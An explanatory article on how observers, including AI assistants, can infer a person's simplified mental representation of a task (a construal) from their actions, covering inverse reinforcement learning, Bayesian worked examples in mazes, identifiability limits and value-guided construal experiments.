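# Inferring a person's mental representation of a task from their actions

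## What a construal is and how it differs from a goal

People rarely consider every detail of a task when they plan. Someone crossing a city keeps a few streets and landmarks in mind and leaves out nearly all the rest. Psychologists call this simplified picture of a task a construal. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether an observer, human or machine, can infer a person's construal from their actions. This is a separate problem from inferring the person's goal, though an observer who gets the construal wrong will often get the goal wrong too.

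Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, illustrate this with Alice, who goes out for coffee. A small bakery sells delicious coffee and her favourite pastry, while at a fast-food franchise she would have to queue and overpay for a decent cup. She strongly prefers the bakery, but it stands in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked. She therefore goes to the fast-food franchise, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she likes fast food better. Alice chose well given what she knew, and the observer reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about her knowledge.

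### The terms, applied to Alice

Researchers usually describe a task like Alice's as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here is where Alice stands. An *action* is something she can do there, such as taking a step north. The *transition dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows each action, or how probable each next state is. A step along the street moves her on, a step against a locked building leaves her where she was, and a step into the unlocked one takes her inside. The *reward* is a number for how much she wants something, say 10 for the bakery and 4 for the franchise, and a reward function assigns these numbers throughout the task. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state, including those Alice never reaches. Her *trajectory* is the sequence of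 states she actually visits and actions she takes. Alice is the demonstrator, and the observer sees only her trajectory.

Ordinary planning computes a good policy from a reward function and the dynamics. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a trajectory and infers a reward function that would make it sensible. The usual method assumes that the demonstrator knows the true dynamics. For each candidate reward function, the observer computes how someone with that reward function would act, then multiplies together the probabilities of the steps Alice took. Someone who loved the bakery and knew about the door would almost certainly have used it. Her walk to the franchise is therefore very improbable if she prefers the bakery and quite probable if she prefers fast food, so the observer infers that she prefers fast food.

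*Inverse planning* is the wider method of asking which mental states would have led a planner to act as the person did. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of someone who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she prefers Mexican food and that she knew the truck was there. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as names from different fields for the same approach. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from a few demonstrations, uses "inverse reinforcement learning" only for recovering a reward function. This narrower usage suits Alice's case better, because her reward is only part of what the observer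 has to get right.

The other part is her *construal*. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, define it as a selection from the cause-and-effect relationships in a task. A construal simplifies only the transition dynamics and leaves the states, actions and rewards unchanged. In their example, someone who wants to pull a coffee table across a living room considers that pulling moves the table, but not that the couch is in the way. The plan is good for the room as the person pictures it, but following it in the real room makes the person back into the couch.

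In Alice's construal, every building in the city is solid. Mark Ho uses nearly the same example in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). He writes that a person can see a building as a single large obstacle or as a network of rooms and hallways that might offer a way through. Seeing it as an obstacle is a gross simplification, but usually the right one, because people rarely walk through buildings to get somewhere else.

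Authors differ on what a construal consists of. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, treat it as a set of objects, so a driver's construal might include the car ahead and omit the one parked across the street. Rane and colleagues describe it as concepts together with what follows from them. A pedestrian whose construal includes the bike lane expects bicycles there, expects cars to mostly keep off it, and knows that someone standing in it could get hit. These differences matter more for the mathematics than for the idea. One explanation of why people settle on one construal over another is the theory of value-guided construal, which holds that people trade off usefulness for planning against simplicity.

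### Four other explanations for the same behaviour

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may like ice, or she may not be paying attention to it. One crossing isn't enough to tell which, but a driver who likes ice should go out of her way to find it, while one who ignores it crosses it only when it lies on a good route. Banerjee and colleagues simulated the inattentive driver and then fitted her behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, which could explain the crossings only by adding a reward for ice. The best-fitting driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. So a reward function cannot always substitute for a missing part of a construal, even when the only aim is to reproduce behaviour.

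A false belief about one fact is closer to a construal, and easier to confuse with it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people an animation of a hungry student who leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected the Mexican truck in the far spot. The student's plan included the far spot, but he misjudged which truck was likely to be there and corrected himself when he looked. If Alice takes buildings to be solid, she has no estimate about doors to correct and no reason to try one.

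Plain error is another possible explanation. Most models of this kind allow for it by letting the probability of an action rise with its expected value, so that the person usually takes the best action and occasionally a worse one. This accounts for slips and lapses, but it fits Alice badly because she makes the same mistake every time. If she ended up at the wrong place at random one day in ten, ten fast-food coffees in a row would happen by chance once in ten billion tries. An observer who can explain her mistakes only as random error will more readily conclude that she likes fast-food coffee. Evans and colleagues warn that if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from an option they prefer, a model that treats the deviations as noise may infer that they never preferred it. Their example is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit.

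The person may also lack the concept altogether. Economists and logicians call this unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In one of his examples, a firm's owner is uncertain whether a lawsuit will come, while a buyer is unaware of the possibility because it hasn't occurred to him. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) makes the same distinction between an uncertain person, who can conceive of the event, and an unaware person, who does not have it in mind. But a person may not have something in mind either because they lack the concept or because they aren't using it. A visitor from a town without bike lanes may have no idea what the painted strip is for, whereas a local cyclist who is on foot and late for a train knows what it is for but isn't thinking about it. Only the cyclist's construal leaves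 out something she could have included.

A puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised in the 1940s shows how a construal differs from a goal, a belief or a concept. He gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this, even though, as Ho points out in his essay, they know that one can tack a box to a wall and they accept the answer as soon as they hear it. They want to solve the puzzle, hold no false belief about boxes and have every concept they need, but they construe the box as a container for tacks and plan accordingly.

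### Where the borders blur

Most cases are less clear than the candle example. Rane and colleagues turned Alice's city into a maze of dark blue blocks, in which some squares, called notches, are light blue and can be walked through. They adapted the task from *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023), which studied how people get stuck in one way of seeing a problem. Suppose one person doesn't notice the difference in shade, and another sees the light square but thinks it is a wall. Both take the same path around the block, although the first has a simplified construal and the second has a false belief.

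The formalism also doesn't distinguish between overlooking the notch and misjudging it. An observer who allows for construals estimates the reward function together with the dynamics in the demonstrator's head, and "the notch is a wall" gives the same dynamics in both cases. The wording of the Alice story is similarly inconsistent. In the 2023 text, she could cut through the buildings "if only she knew" that they were unlocked. In the peer-reviewed version, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024), she could do so "if only she noticed". Either reading stops the observer from inferring a love of fast food, so the ambiguity is harmless for estimating what Alice wants, but it leaves a gap for anyone who wants to know what is in her head.

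In principle, her choices could close some of that gap. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) shows that unawareness of an event can be seen in behaviour, because neither the event nor its opposite affects what the person chooses. If Alice is convinced that the building is locked, she should accept a bet that it is. If she has never thought about whether it is locked, a prize that depends on the door should not affect her choice. But offering her the bet would make her think about the door. A walk across town also contains no bets, so an observer with only her trajectory cannot run the test.

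### What goes wrong when an assistant mixes them up

An assistant that has learned that Alice prefers fast food will help her get more of it, perhaps by ordering ahead or finding the nearest branch when she travels. Telling her about the door would have helped her more. Rane and colleagues list more realistic cases. People who don't apply for financial aid because they have never heard of it are not showing a lack of interest. A driver who merges toward a car in the blind spot does not want to hit it, and an automatic braking system should not assume otherwise. A shopper who overlooked a cheaper product has not shown a preference for expensive ones.

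The mistake also leads to wrong predictions. One morning Alice sees a neighbour come out of the building with a bag of pastries. An observer who thinks she prefers fast food will expect her at the franchise the next day as usual, but one who has inferred that she treats buildings as solid will expect her to switch at once, without having to assume that her tastes changed.

An assistant should not assume that every odd choice comes from not noticing something. Some people know about the aid and do not want it, and an assistant that keeps explaining it to them is a nuisance or worse. Alice's single walk does not show whether she failed to notice something or made an informed choice. If she treats every building as solid, she ends up at the franchise whichever place she prefers, so the walk is no evidence about her preference.

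### Checking a representation that nobody can see

The explanations "she prefers fast food" and "she did not know about the door" can both account for the walk perfectly, and observing more walks of the same kind will not show which is right. Research on construals therefore depends on evidence about the person's representation beyond the actions used to infer it. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues recorded people's planning operations one at a time, and could then tell apart models that predict the same final decision.

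The cleanest way to check the estimation method is to test it on simulated drivers, because the correct answer is known. Banerjee and colleagues set how strongly each simulated driver ignores ice, generate the driving, and compare the estimate with the setting. But the simulated drivers choose their construals by the same rules that the method assumes, so success shows only that the method works if people follow those rules too, and they may not.

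With real people, researchers can test memory. Ho and colleagues had participants plan a route through a maze, then showed them two obstacles, only one of which had been in the maze. They assumed that people better remember the obstacles they considered while planning. Since people might also remember an obstacle from looking at it or steering past it, separate groups saw the same patterns or followed the same paths without planning. The researchers also asked participants how aware of an obstacle they had been. These self-reports are easy to collect but rather indirect. Ho and colleagues call them a step removed from memory, which is already a step removed from the construal. Schipper notes that "aware" can mean either knowing something or paying attention to it, so two participants might be answering different questions.

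Gaze and mouse records provide evidence about planning while it happens. In another version of the maze task, obstacles stayed invisible until the participant moved the mouse over them, so the mouse movements showed which obstacles each person inspected. Eye tracking provides a similar record without hiding anything. With either method, a person may look at an object without planning with it, for example by looking at a notch and still taking it for part of the wall.

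Baker and colleagues, Evans and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all compare their models with the judgments of people who watched or read about somebody's actions. This is good evidence about how people interpret one another, but it doesn't test whether a model correctly infers what the person acting was thinking. The student at the food trucks, for example, is a triangle in an animation, so he has no actual beliefs to compare with the viewers' judgments.

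The remaining test is to predict new behaviour. It is weaker than examining memory or gaze because it again relies on actions, and it cannot separate two representations that also lead to the same choice in the new situation. It is useful when the rival explanations lead to different choices. For example, if the courtyard gate were open to the street one day and Alice walked straight in to the bakery, it would be hard to maintain that she had been going to the franchise for the coffee.

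## What actions can and cannot reveal in theory

An observer who has seen only Alice's walk has to ask what different people would have done in her place, then use Bayes' rule to turn the answers into probabilities. Rane and colleagues write the rule both for an observer who assumes Alice knows the city and for one who also tries to infer how she pictures it.

### Two versions of the posterior

Let ζ stand for the trajectory and R for a candidate reward function. An observer who asks only about wants computes

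P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of that reward function after seeing the trajectory. P(R) is the *prior*, its probability beforehand. P(ζ | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that reward function would have acted this way. P(ζ) is the same for every candidate, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

The likelihood is a product with one factor for each step:

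P(ζ | R) = π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s for someone who has the reward function R and plans with the true dynamics T. Where a step leads may also depend on chance, but those probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, so they cancel.

The policy π is noisy. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the total reward the planner expects after taking the action and β sets the amount of noise. When β is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, she picks almost at random. If Alice chooses between a bakery worth 10 and a franchise worth 4, a β of about 2 sends her to the franchise 5% of the time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers reached this formula from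 different starting points. In the economists' version, the person always takes her best option but has passing reasons that the observer can't see, while in the machine-learning version, the randomness is part of her policy. In both versions, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, and each mistake is independent of the others, whereas someone who has misconstrued the task makes the same mistake every time.

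The joint version adds a second unknown, the construed dynamics T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

The likelihood is the same product as before, except that π now describes someone who plans with T̃. The prior covers pairs of a reward function and a construal. To find the probability that Alice prefers the bakery, the observer adds up the posterior probabilities of all pairs in which she does. The ordinary observer is a special case of the joint one, in which the prior gives probability only to pairs with T̃ = T.

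### A worked example with three mazes

Suppose a person walks through three mazes, each with two goals, A and B. In mazes 1 and 2, the only way to A is through a kind of shortcut that is easy to overlook, and she goes to B. In maze 3, the way to A is open, and she goes to A. Before watching her, an observer assigns a 50% probability to her preferring A and, independently, a 50% probability to her having noticed that such shortcuts exist. Whichever goal she intends to reach, she ends up at the other one 5% of the time. For simplicity, each walk counts as a single choice.

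| The person | Maze 1: goes to B | Maze 2: goes to B | Maze 3: goes to A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers A, noticed the shortcut | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0024 |
| prefers A, missed the shortcut | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8574 |
| prefers B, noticed the shortcut | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0451 |
| prefers B, missed the shortcut | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0451 |

An observer who assumes that she noticed the shortcut compares only the two "noticed" rows, so the posterior for "prefers A" is 0.0024 / (0.0024 + 0.0451), or 5%. The joint observer sees the same three walks but uses all four rows, and gets (0.0024 + 0.8574) / 0.95, or about 90%.

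The joint observer gets this result mostly because the mazes differ. After maze 1 alone, the posterior for A is 34%. Maze 2 repeats the situation and moves it to 33%. More mazes like it would leave the posterior at one third, because three of the four kinds of person keep going to B and only one of those three prefers A. Maze 3 raises it to 90% because it is open and so shows which goal she prefers. Her trips to B in the other two mazes become evidence that she missed the shortcut only once her preference is clear. Rane and colleagues used mazes of this kind to test the joint method on simulated walkers.

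The result also depends on the observer's prior on noticing. An observer who starts out 90% sure that people notice such shortcuts ends up 66% sure that the person prefers A, and one who starts out 99% sure ends up only 19% sure. The priors on noticing and preference may also depend on each other. According to the theory of value-guided construal, people represent what is useful for their plans, and a shortcut to A is useful only to someone who wants A. Suppose the observer therefore expects 80% of those who prefer A to notice it, but only 20% of those who prefer B. Going to B in maze 1 then lowers the probability that the person prefers A to 19% instead of 34%. After all three mazes, that probability is 79%.

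Actions in these mazes can't show whether someone failed to notice the shortcut or disliked it. Someone who prefers A but hates narrow passages also goes to B, B and A, and her product would also be 0.8574. If the observer has not included this kind of person among the candidates, the joint method will correctly infer her favourite goal but wrongly assign 95% probability to her not having noticed the shortcut.

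### How wrong can the ordinary observer be?

Rane and colleagues also give a formula for the damage. Imagine a machine that infers a reward function from the person's behaviour and then acts on it in the real task. The performance gap is the difference in total reward, by the person's own standards, between a machine that ignored her construal and one that allowed for it. The formula is

gap ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

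The discount factor γ makes each step's reward count for a little less than the one before. |R|max is the size of the largest reward. To calculate the mismatch between the true and construed dynamics, one sums the absolute differences in the probabilities of the next states for each state and action, then takes the largest sum. If a step into a passage really leads through it but the person thinks she would stay where she is, the probabilities of those two outcomes each differ by 1, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible value.

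Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and conclude that the risk of ignoring construals grows rapidly with the discount factor, the largest reward and the mismatch. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and a high limit doesn't show that the actual risk is high.

The limit is also too loose to be useful here. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, it equals 90 times the mismatch. If a person wrongly thinks a passage is blocked, the mismatch is 2 and the limit is 180. But total reward in such a task always lies between −10 and 10, so the gap can never exceed 20, and the formula gives a tighter limit only if the mismatch is below about 0.22. In a maze where each step has only one possible outcome, the mismatch is either 0 or 2, and at 2 the formula helps only if the discount factor is below one half.

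The bound comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, and Rane and colleagues copied it correctly. But the original concerns an expert who acts in a world with different dynamics, such as someone driving a car that handles differently from the learner's. A person with a construal plans in an imagined world but acts in the real one. This makes no difference for Alice, because she never tries the door and walks as she would if it were locked. It does matter for the person who backs into the couch while moving a coffee table, since the table would have crossed the imagined room without trouble, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof also assumes that the expert acts optimally. Viano and colleagues add a second term for an expert who chooses noisily, as Rane and colleagues' demonstrator does. In a task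 with four actions and the numbers above, that term is more than 4,000.

Their evidence that the bound is tight is an example with three states. From the start state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step and the other to a bad state worth −1. In the expert's world the good action sometimes fails and leads to the bad state, while in the learner's world it never fails. The learner sees how often the expert ends up in the bad state and goes there just as often. The gap in this example is γ/(1 − γ) times the mismatch, or 9 times the mismatch at a discount factor of 0.9. So the gap can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but at a tenth of the rate the bound allows.

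The example is a better reason to take construals seriously than the bound is. If the mismatch is 2, the good action always fails for the expert, so she ends up in the bad place whatever she does. The learner could easily reach the good place but goes to the bad one on purpose. The gap is 18 out of a possible 20. This is a small version of the case of Alice and the franchise, and it proves that a large error can occur, but not how often it does. In the grid experiments of Viano and colleagues, the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, but the mismatch stayed below 0.4.

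### Why one environment is not enough

Even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every state cannot, in general, infer a unique explanation. Rawat and Rust count 30 free parameters in a policy for a maze with ten squares and four actions, but 431 in the rewards, believed dynamics and discount factor that could have produced it. The joint observer in the worked example avoided this problem by considering only two construals and two rankings of the goals.

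Knowing the person's dynamics would remove most, but not all, of the unknowns. Suppose someone pays Alice 5 whenever she enters the market square and charges her 5 whenever she leaves it. On any trip that ends elsewhere, the payments cancel, apart from discounting, so her best route stays the same and no observer can tell from her walks whether her reward function includes them. Researchers call adding such payments *potential shaping*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier proofs to tasks with continuous states and actions, showing that with fixed dynamics, behaviour determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that never arise.

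The ambiguity is harmless while the city stays as it is. But the fitted reward function assigns rewards to actions, and the reward for a step depends on where that step used to lead. If the city changes and the step leads elsewhere, the rewards no longer cancel out, and two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well predict different walks. A similar problem arises when the observer leaves something out of the model. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that the learned reward can then reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. For example, a reward function fitted to Alice's commute may reflect her mental map of the city as much as her preferences.

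One remedy is to watch the person in several environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward function up to a constant. Because demonstrations are expensive, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms for choosing the environments, with a guarantee on how many demonstrations they need.

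These results assume that the demonstrator knows the dynamics. A person's construal can make environments that the observer chose for their differences look the same. For example, an observer may pick two cities because each has an unlocked building that opens a way through in a different place, but they may look the same to Alice, who treats all buildings as solid. A change helps if it affects the task as she pictures it, as the open route in maze 3 does.

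Economists usually make the same assumption, which they call *rational expectations*. It means that people's beliefs about what follows from their actions match the actual probabilities. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows the advantage of this assumption, which is that the observer can read a person's expectations directly from the recorded transitions and concentrate on her tastes and how much she favours the present. The assumption also rules out the possibility that she is working with a simplified picture of the task.

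An observer can instead fix the rewards and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis servers, who plausibly get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. If the observer assumes these rewards and restricts the form the servers' beliefs can take, their choices of where to serve show how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. Banerjee and colleagues' attention-aware inverse planning similarly takes a driver's rewards as given and estimates only the biases in attention. Neither approach works for Alice, because the observer also has to infer how much she likes the bakery.

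*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) summarises a method by An, Hu and Xiao for estimating a person's beliefs without assuming that they are correct. For a task with a deadline, the method requires rewards and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. As the deadline approaches, less time remains but tastes and beliefs don't change, so changes in behaviour carry information about what the person expects. For a task without a deadline, the method requires the person to have rational expectations about one of the state variables. It could apply to someone who misjudges one part of a task and is right about another, provided the observer knows which part is which.

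In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume conditions that make the observer's task easier. Their agent, an AI system, acts optimally on an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where the observer watches. The observer also sees how much each outcome is worth to the agent. In their example, the agent chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. Two possible internal models agree on everything observable but make different predictions once another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under one model, the first treatment then succeeds in 20% of cases and the second in 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%, so the agent's best choice depends on which model it has.

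Behaviour sometimes rules out a decision in a new setting, and Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when. In the medical example, behaviour only narrows the difference in expected success between the treatments to a range of −0.4 to 0.8, which leaves both choices possible. Alice's observer has less information, because Alice's construal is wrong about the city where the observer watches her.

### Separating wants from faulty planning

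All these results assume some limit on how badly a person might plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) remove that limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and false beliefs, so it also includes her construal of the task. They assume the observer knows her complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so no further observation can help.

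For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three explanations of Alice's behaviour are especially cheap to construct:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour whatever the reward.
- She wants to take exactly the steps she takes, each for its own sake, and her planner always picks the most rewarding next step.
- She hates every step she takes, and her planner always picks the worst one.

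All three explanations match Alice's behaviour perfectly, but none is believable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and reward function fitting Alice needs only a short extra instruction, "run this planner on this reward", to produce her policy. The shortest program for her policy is therefore not much longer than the shortest program for any explanation of it. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three absurd explanations, so they are about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

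Alice would also behave the same way if all her wants were reversed and she planned for what she liked least. The program for this explanation is longer than the sensible one by little more than two minus signs. In the three mazes, this means adding a person who always heads for the goal she likes less among those she thinks she can reach. If the observer considers her as probable as a person who plans normally, the posterior for "prefers A" falls from 90% to exactly 50%. The posterior for having missed the shortcut stays at 95%, so in this small example the observer can still infer the person's construal but not which goal she prefers. The observer could no longer infer the construal if the possibilities also included a planner that ignores both rewards and mazes and simply reproduces the walks.

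The proofs depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the instructions above are short. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to spell out many particular biases, such as how far an irrelevant number raises the price people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, also disagree about what counts as rational. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image would be about as short as the sensible explanation, so a preference for simplicity would not give a reason to choose between them.

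Even if the shortest program for Alice's behaviour contains a map of the city and a liking for coffee, an observer can't tell from its length which part to call a want. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who calls with a hand that loses only if her opponent has two particular cards. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that he will. These wants are opposite but lead to the same call, so the observer would have to see how she reached the decision and be able to tell which part of her thinking was about the cards and which was about his manner.

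Memory tests and gaze records give crude evidence of how someone reached a decision. They help show how the person represents the task rather than what the person wants, and interpreting them requires separate assumptions about how memory or gaze relates to planning. Researchers can test those assumptions in experiments where they set the goal and participants have no reason to hide it.

The other solution is to restrict the planners. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, and note that people must share some, since they often agree about what others want. The joint posterior contains one such assumption, that people head for what they want on the map they have, apart from random slips. Value-guided construal would narrow the choice further by specifying which maps people are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann are doubtful about explaining biases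 as an efficient use of limited thought, because this is extremely hard in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution. This is a fair objection to a general theory of irrationality, but value-guided construal covers only what people include in a plan and takes their goals as given.

Observing a person in varied tasks helps once the observer has restricted the set of possible planners, as when maze 3 raised the posterior for A from 33% to 90%. Without that restriction, varied tasks don't solve the problem, because the argument holds even when the observer knows the complete policy.

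### What choices among options reveal

Economists have worked out several cases in which choices alone show something about how a person represents her options. These cases rely on observing how her choice changes when options are added or removed.

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) consider a person who picks the best of the options she notices. They assume that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices. So if removing an option she didn't choose changes her choice, she must have noticed the removed option.

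Suppose a menu offers curry, soup and salad, and a woman orders the curry. The next day there is no salad, and she orders the soup. If she had not noticed the salad on the first day, she would have ordered the curry again on the second, so she must have noticed the salad and preferred the curry. On the third day the salad is back, the soup is gone, and she orders the salad. By the same reasoning, she noticed the soup on the first day and preferred the curry to that too. Curry is therefore her favourite, and she must have overlooked it on the second and third days, when it was still on the menu. An observer who assumed she noticed every dish each day could find no ranking of the dishes that fits these choices.

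The method thus recovers both attention and inattention without any prior over construals. But the woman must have a fixed ranking without ties and never order by mistake, since a single mistake would look like evidence of what she noticed. The assumption about unnoticed options can also fail, because a blank space where the salad used to be may draw her eye to the line above it. Many choices also reveal nothing. If she had ordered the curry every day, she might have noticed all three dishes or only the curry. Similarly, Alice's walk to the franchise each morning doesn't reveal whether she considered the door she passes.

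Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, study what a person's choices between menus reveal about the tastes he expects he might have when he later picks from the menu. If a man booking a table for next week prefers a restaurant with steak and fish to one with only steak and to one with only fish, he must foresee at least two possible tastes. If adding fish to the steak menu makes it no better for him, he foresees no taste that would make him prefer fish. Enough choices of this kind, including choices between menus of lotteries, determine a unique set of tastes he foresees.

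For this to work, the man must rank all menus consistently, without sudden jumps when a menu changes slightly. If he prefers one menu to another, he must still do so when a lottery mixes each of them with the same third menu. He must also value options only for the chance to pick them later, so that adding a tempting dessert never makes a menu worse. The method then recovers a list of his possible tastes, counting two circumstances as one if he would rank everything the same way in both, but it doesn't recover how likely he thinks each taste is. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a strong craving for fish leads to the same bookings as a one-in-five chance of a craving half as strong.

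This difficulty applies to beliefs in general, because ordinary choices cannot reveal them unless the observer assumes that outcomes are worth the same in every state of the world. A bet on whether the building's door is locked shows what Alice believes only if ten euros are worth as much to her when she can reach the bakery as when she can't. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) proposes adding a proxy, an extra event in which she has no stake once the state of the door is settled. Her choices can then reveal how likely she thinks the proxy is if the door is locked and if it is open, and these conditional beliefs determine her belief about the door. The observer can choose a convenient proxy, but the choices offered to Alice still have to mention the door.

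In Ellis and Masatlioglu's *Choice with Endogenous Categorization* (2022), a person sorts options into categories in a way that depends on a frame, such as the price she is used to paying. She weighs the options' attributes differently in each category. A shopper might pay three euros for an extra point of quality among wines she regards as cheap, but only one euro among those she regards as expensive. If her usual price rises and a bottle passes from "expensive" to "cheap", her ranking of it against other bottles can change even though its price and quality have stayed the same.

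To learn about her categories from such reversals, an observer must know which attributes she cares about and which frame she is using, and must assume that she weighs those attributes consistently within a category. The change of frame matters because, if her usual price never moved, an ordinary taste for quality that weakens as wines get more expensive could produce much the same purchases.

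## Experiments on what people represent when they plan

A maze with seven obstacles allows 128 construals, one for each subset of obstacles a person might have in mind, and many of them lead to the same path. An observer therefore needs an account of which construals people tend to form. Ho and colleagues proposed value-guided construal and tested it by asking people, after they had planned, what they had noticed and remembered. Other researchers have since used the same mazes, and sometimes the same data, to argue for different accounts. All of these studies measure construals by means other than inferring them from paths, and an observer can use their findings as a starting point for that inference.

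### How value-guided construal works

The theory begins with a list of simple cause-and-effect relations. In a maze, pressing an arrow key moves a circle one square, and each obstacle adds a relation of its own, which is that a circle trying to enter its squares stays where it is. A construal c is any subset of these relations. To turn the subset into rules that a person can plan with, Ho and colleagues multiply the relations together:

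P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ φ₁(s′ | s, a) × φ₂(s′ | s, a) × …

Each φ is one relation in the construal and assigns a weight to every possible next state s′. The model multiplies the weights for each s′ and rescales the products so that they add up to one. It also gives each key press a one in 100,000 chance of doing nothing. This chance is needed because an obstacle assigns zero weight to entering its squares. When a key press would move the circle into an obstacle, staying put is the only outcome left, and rescaling raises its probability to one. If the construal omits the obstacle, the circle passes straight through.

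The person then works out the best plan, π_c, as if the construal were the whole truth. The theory scores this plan in the real maze, where the omitted obstacles still block the way, and subtracts a cost for complexity:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for *value of representation*, U(π_c) is the plan's score in the real maze, and |c| is the number of relations in the construal. Each step subtracts one point until the circle reaches the goal, so keeping an obstacle in mind lowers the VOR as much as one extra step does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a plan that gets stuck forever scores −100.

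Suppose the shortest route to the goal would take ten steps, but obstacle A blocks it and the detour takes twelve. Obstacle B is in a corner, where it doesn't affect either route.

| Obstacles in the construal | What happens in the real maze | Score of the plan | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | walks into A and stays there | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | goes round | −11.4 | 1 | −12.4 |
| B | walks into A and stays there | −100 | 1 | −101 |
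| A and B | goes round | −11.4 | 2 | −13.4 |

The best construal contains only A. Since people may not always find the best construal, the theory gives each one a probability proportional to exp(VOR(c)/α), a softmax. Ho and colleagues fixed α at 0.1 before collecting data. With this value, the construal with A alone is about 22,000 times as probable as the one with both obstacles. The predicted probability that a person has an obstacle in mind is the sum of the probabilities of all construals that contain it. Here, that sum is almost 1 for A and almost 0 for B.

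A is on the route the person does not take. Value-guided construal thus predicts that people keep in mind some things they never go near, when those things are why they chose their path.

The predictions are close to all or nothing unless two construals have nearly equal values. In a second version of the theory, the person can revise the construal partway through planning, with a penalty for each relation added, which makes the predictions more gradual. Under this version, an obstacle that affects only the first few moves gets less attention than one that matters for most of the route.

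Ho and colleagues calculated the predictions by planning with every possible construal and scoring each plan. They do not suggest that people do this, and they leave open how people find a good construal.

### The maze experiments

In the first study, 161 people recruited online used the arrow keys to move a circle through twelve mazes. Every maze was a grid of 11 by 11 squares with a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles, and the whole layout was visible at once. Participants earned ten cents for each maze if they kept moving. After each maze, they saw it again with the seven obstacles highlighted one at a time, and rated on an eight-point scale how aware of each obstacle they had been at any point.

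People could have noticed obstacles while moving through the maze, so in the next study the obstacles disappeared after the first step. On half of the trials, the maze also ended after two steps and people gave their ratings immediately.

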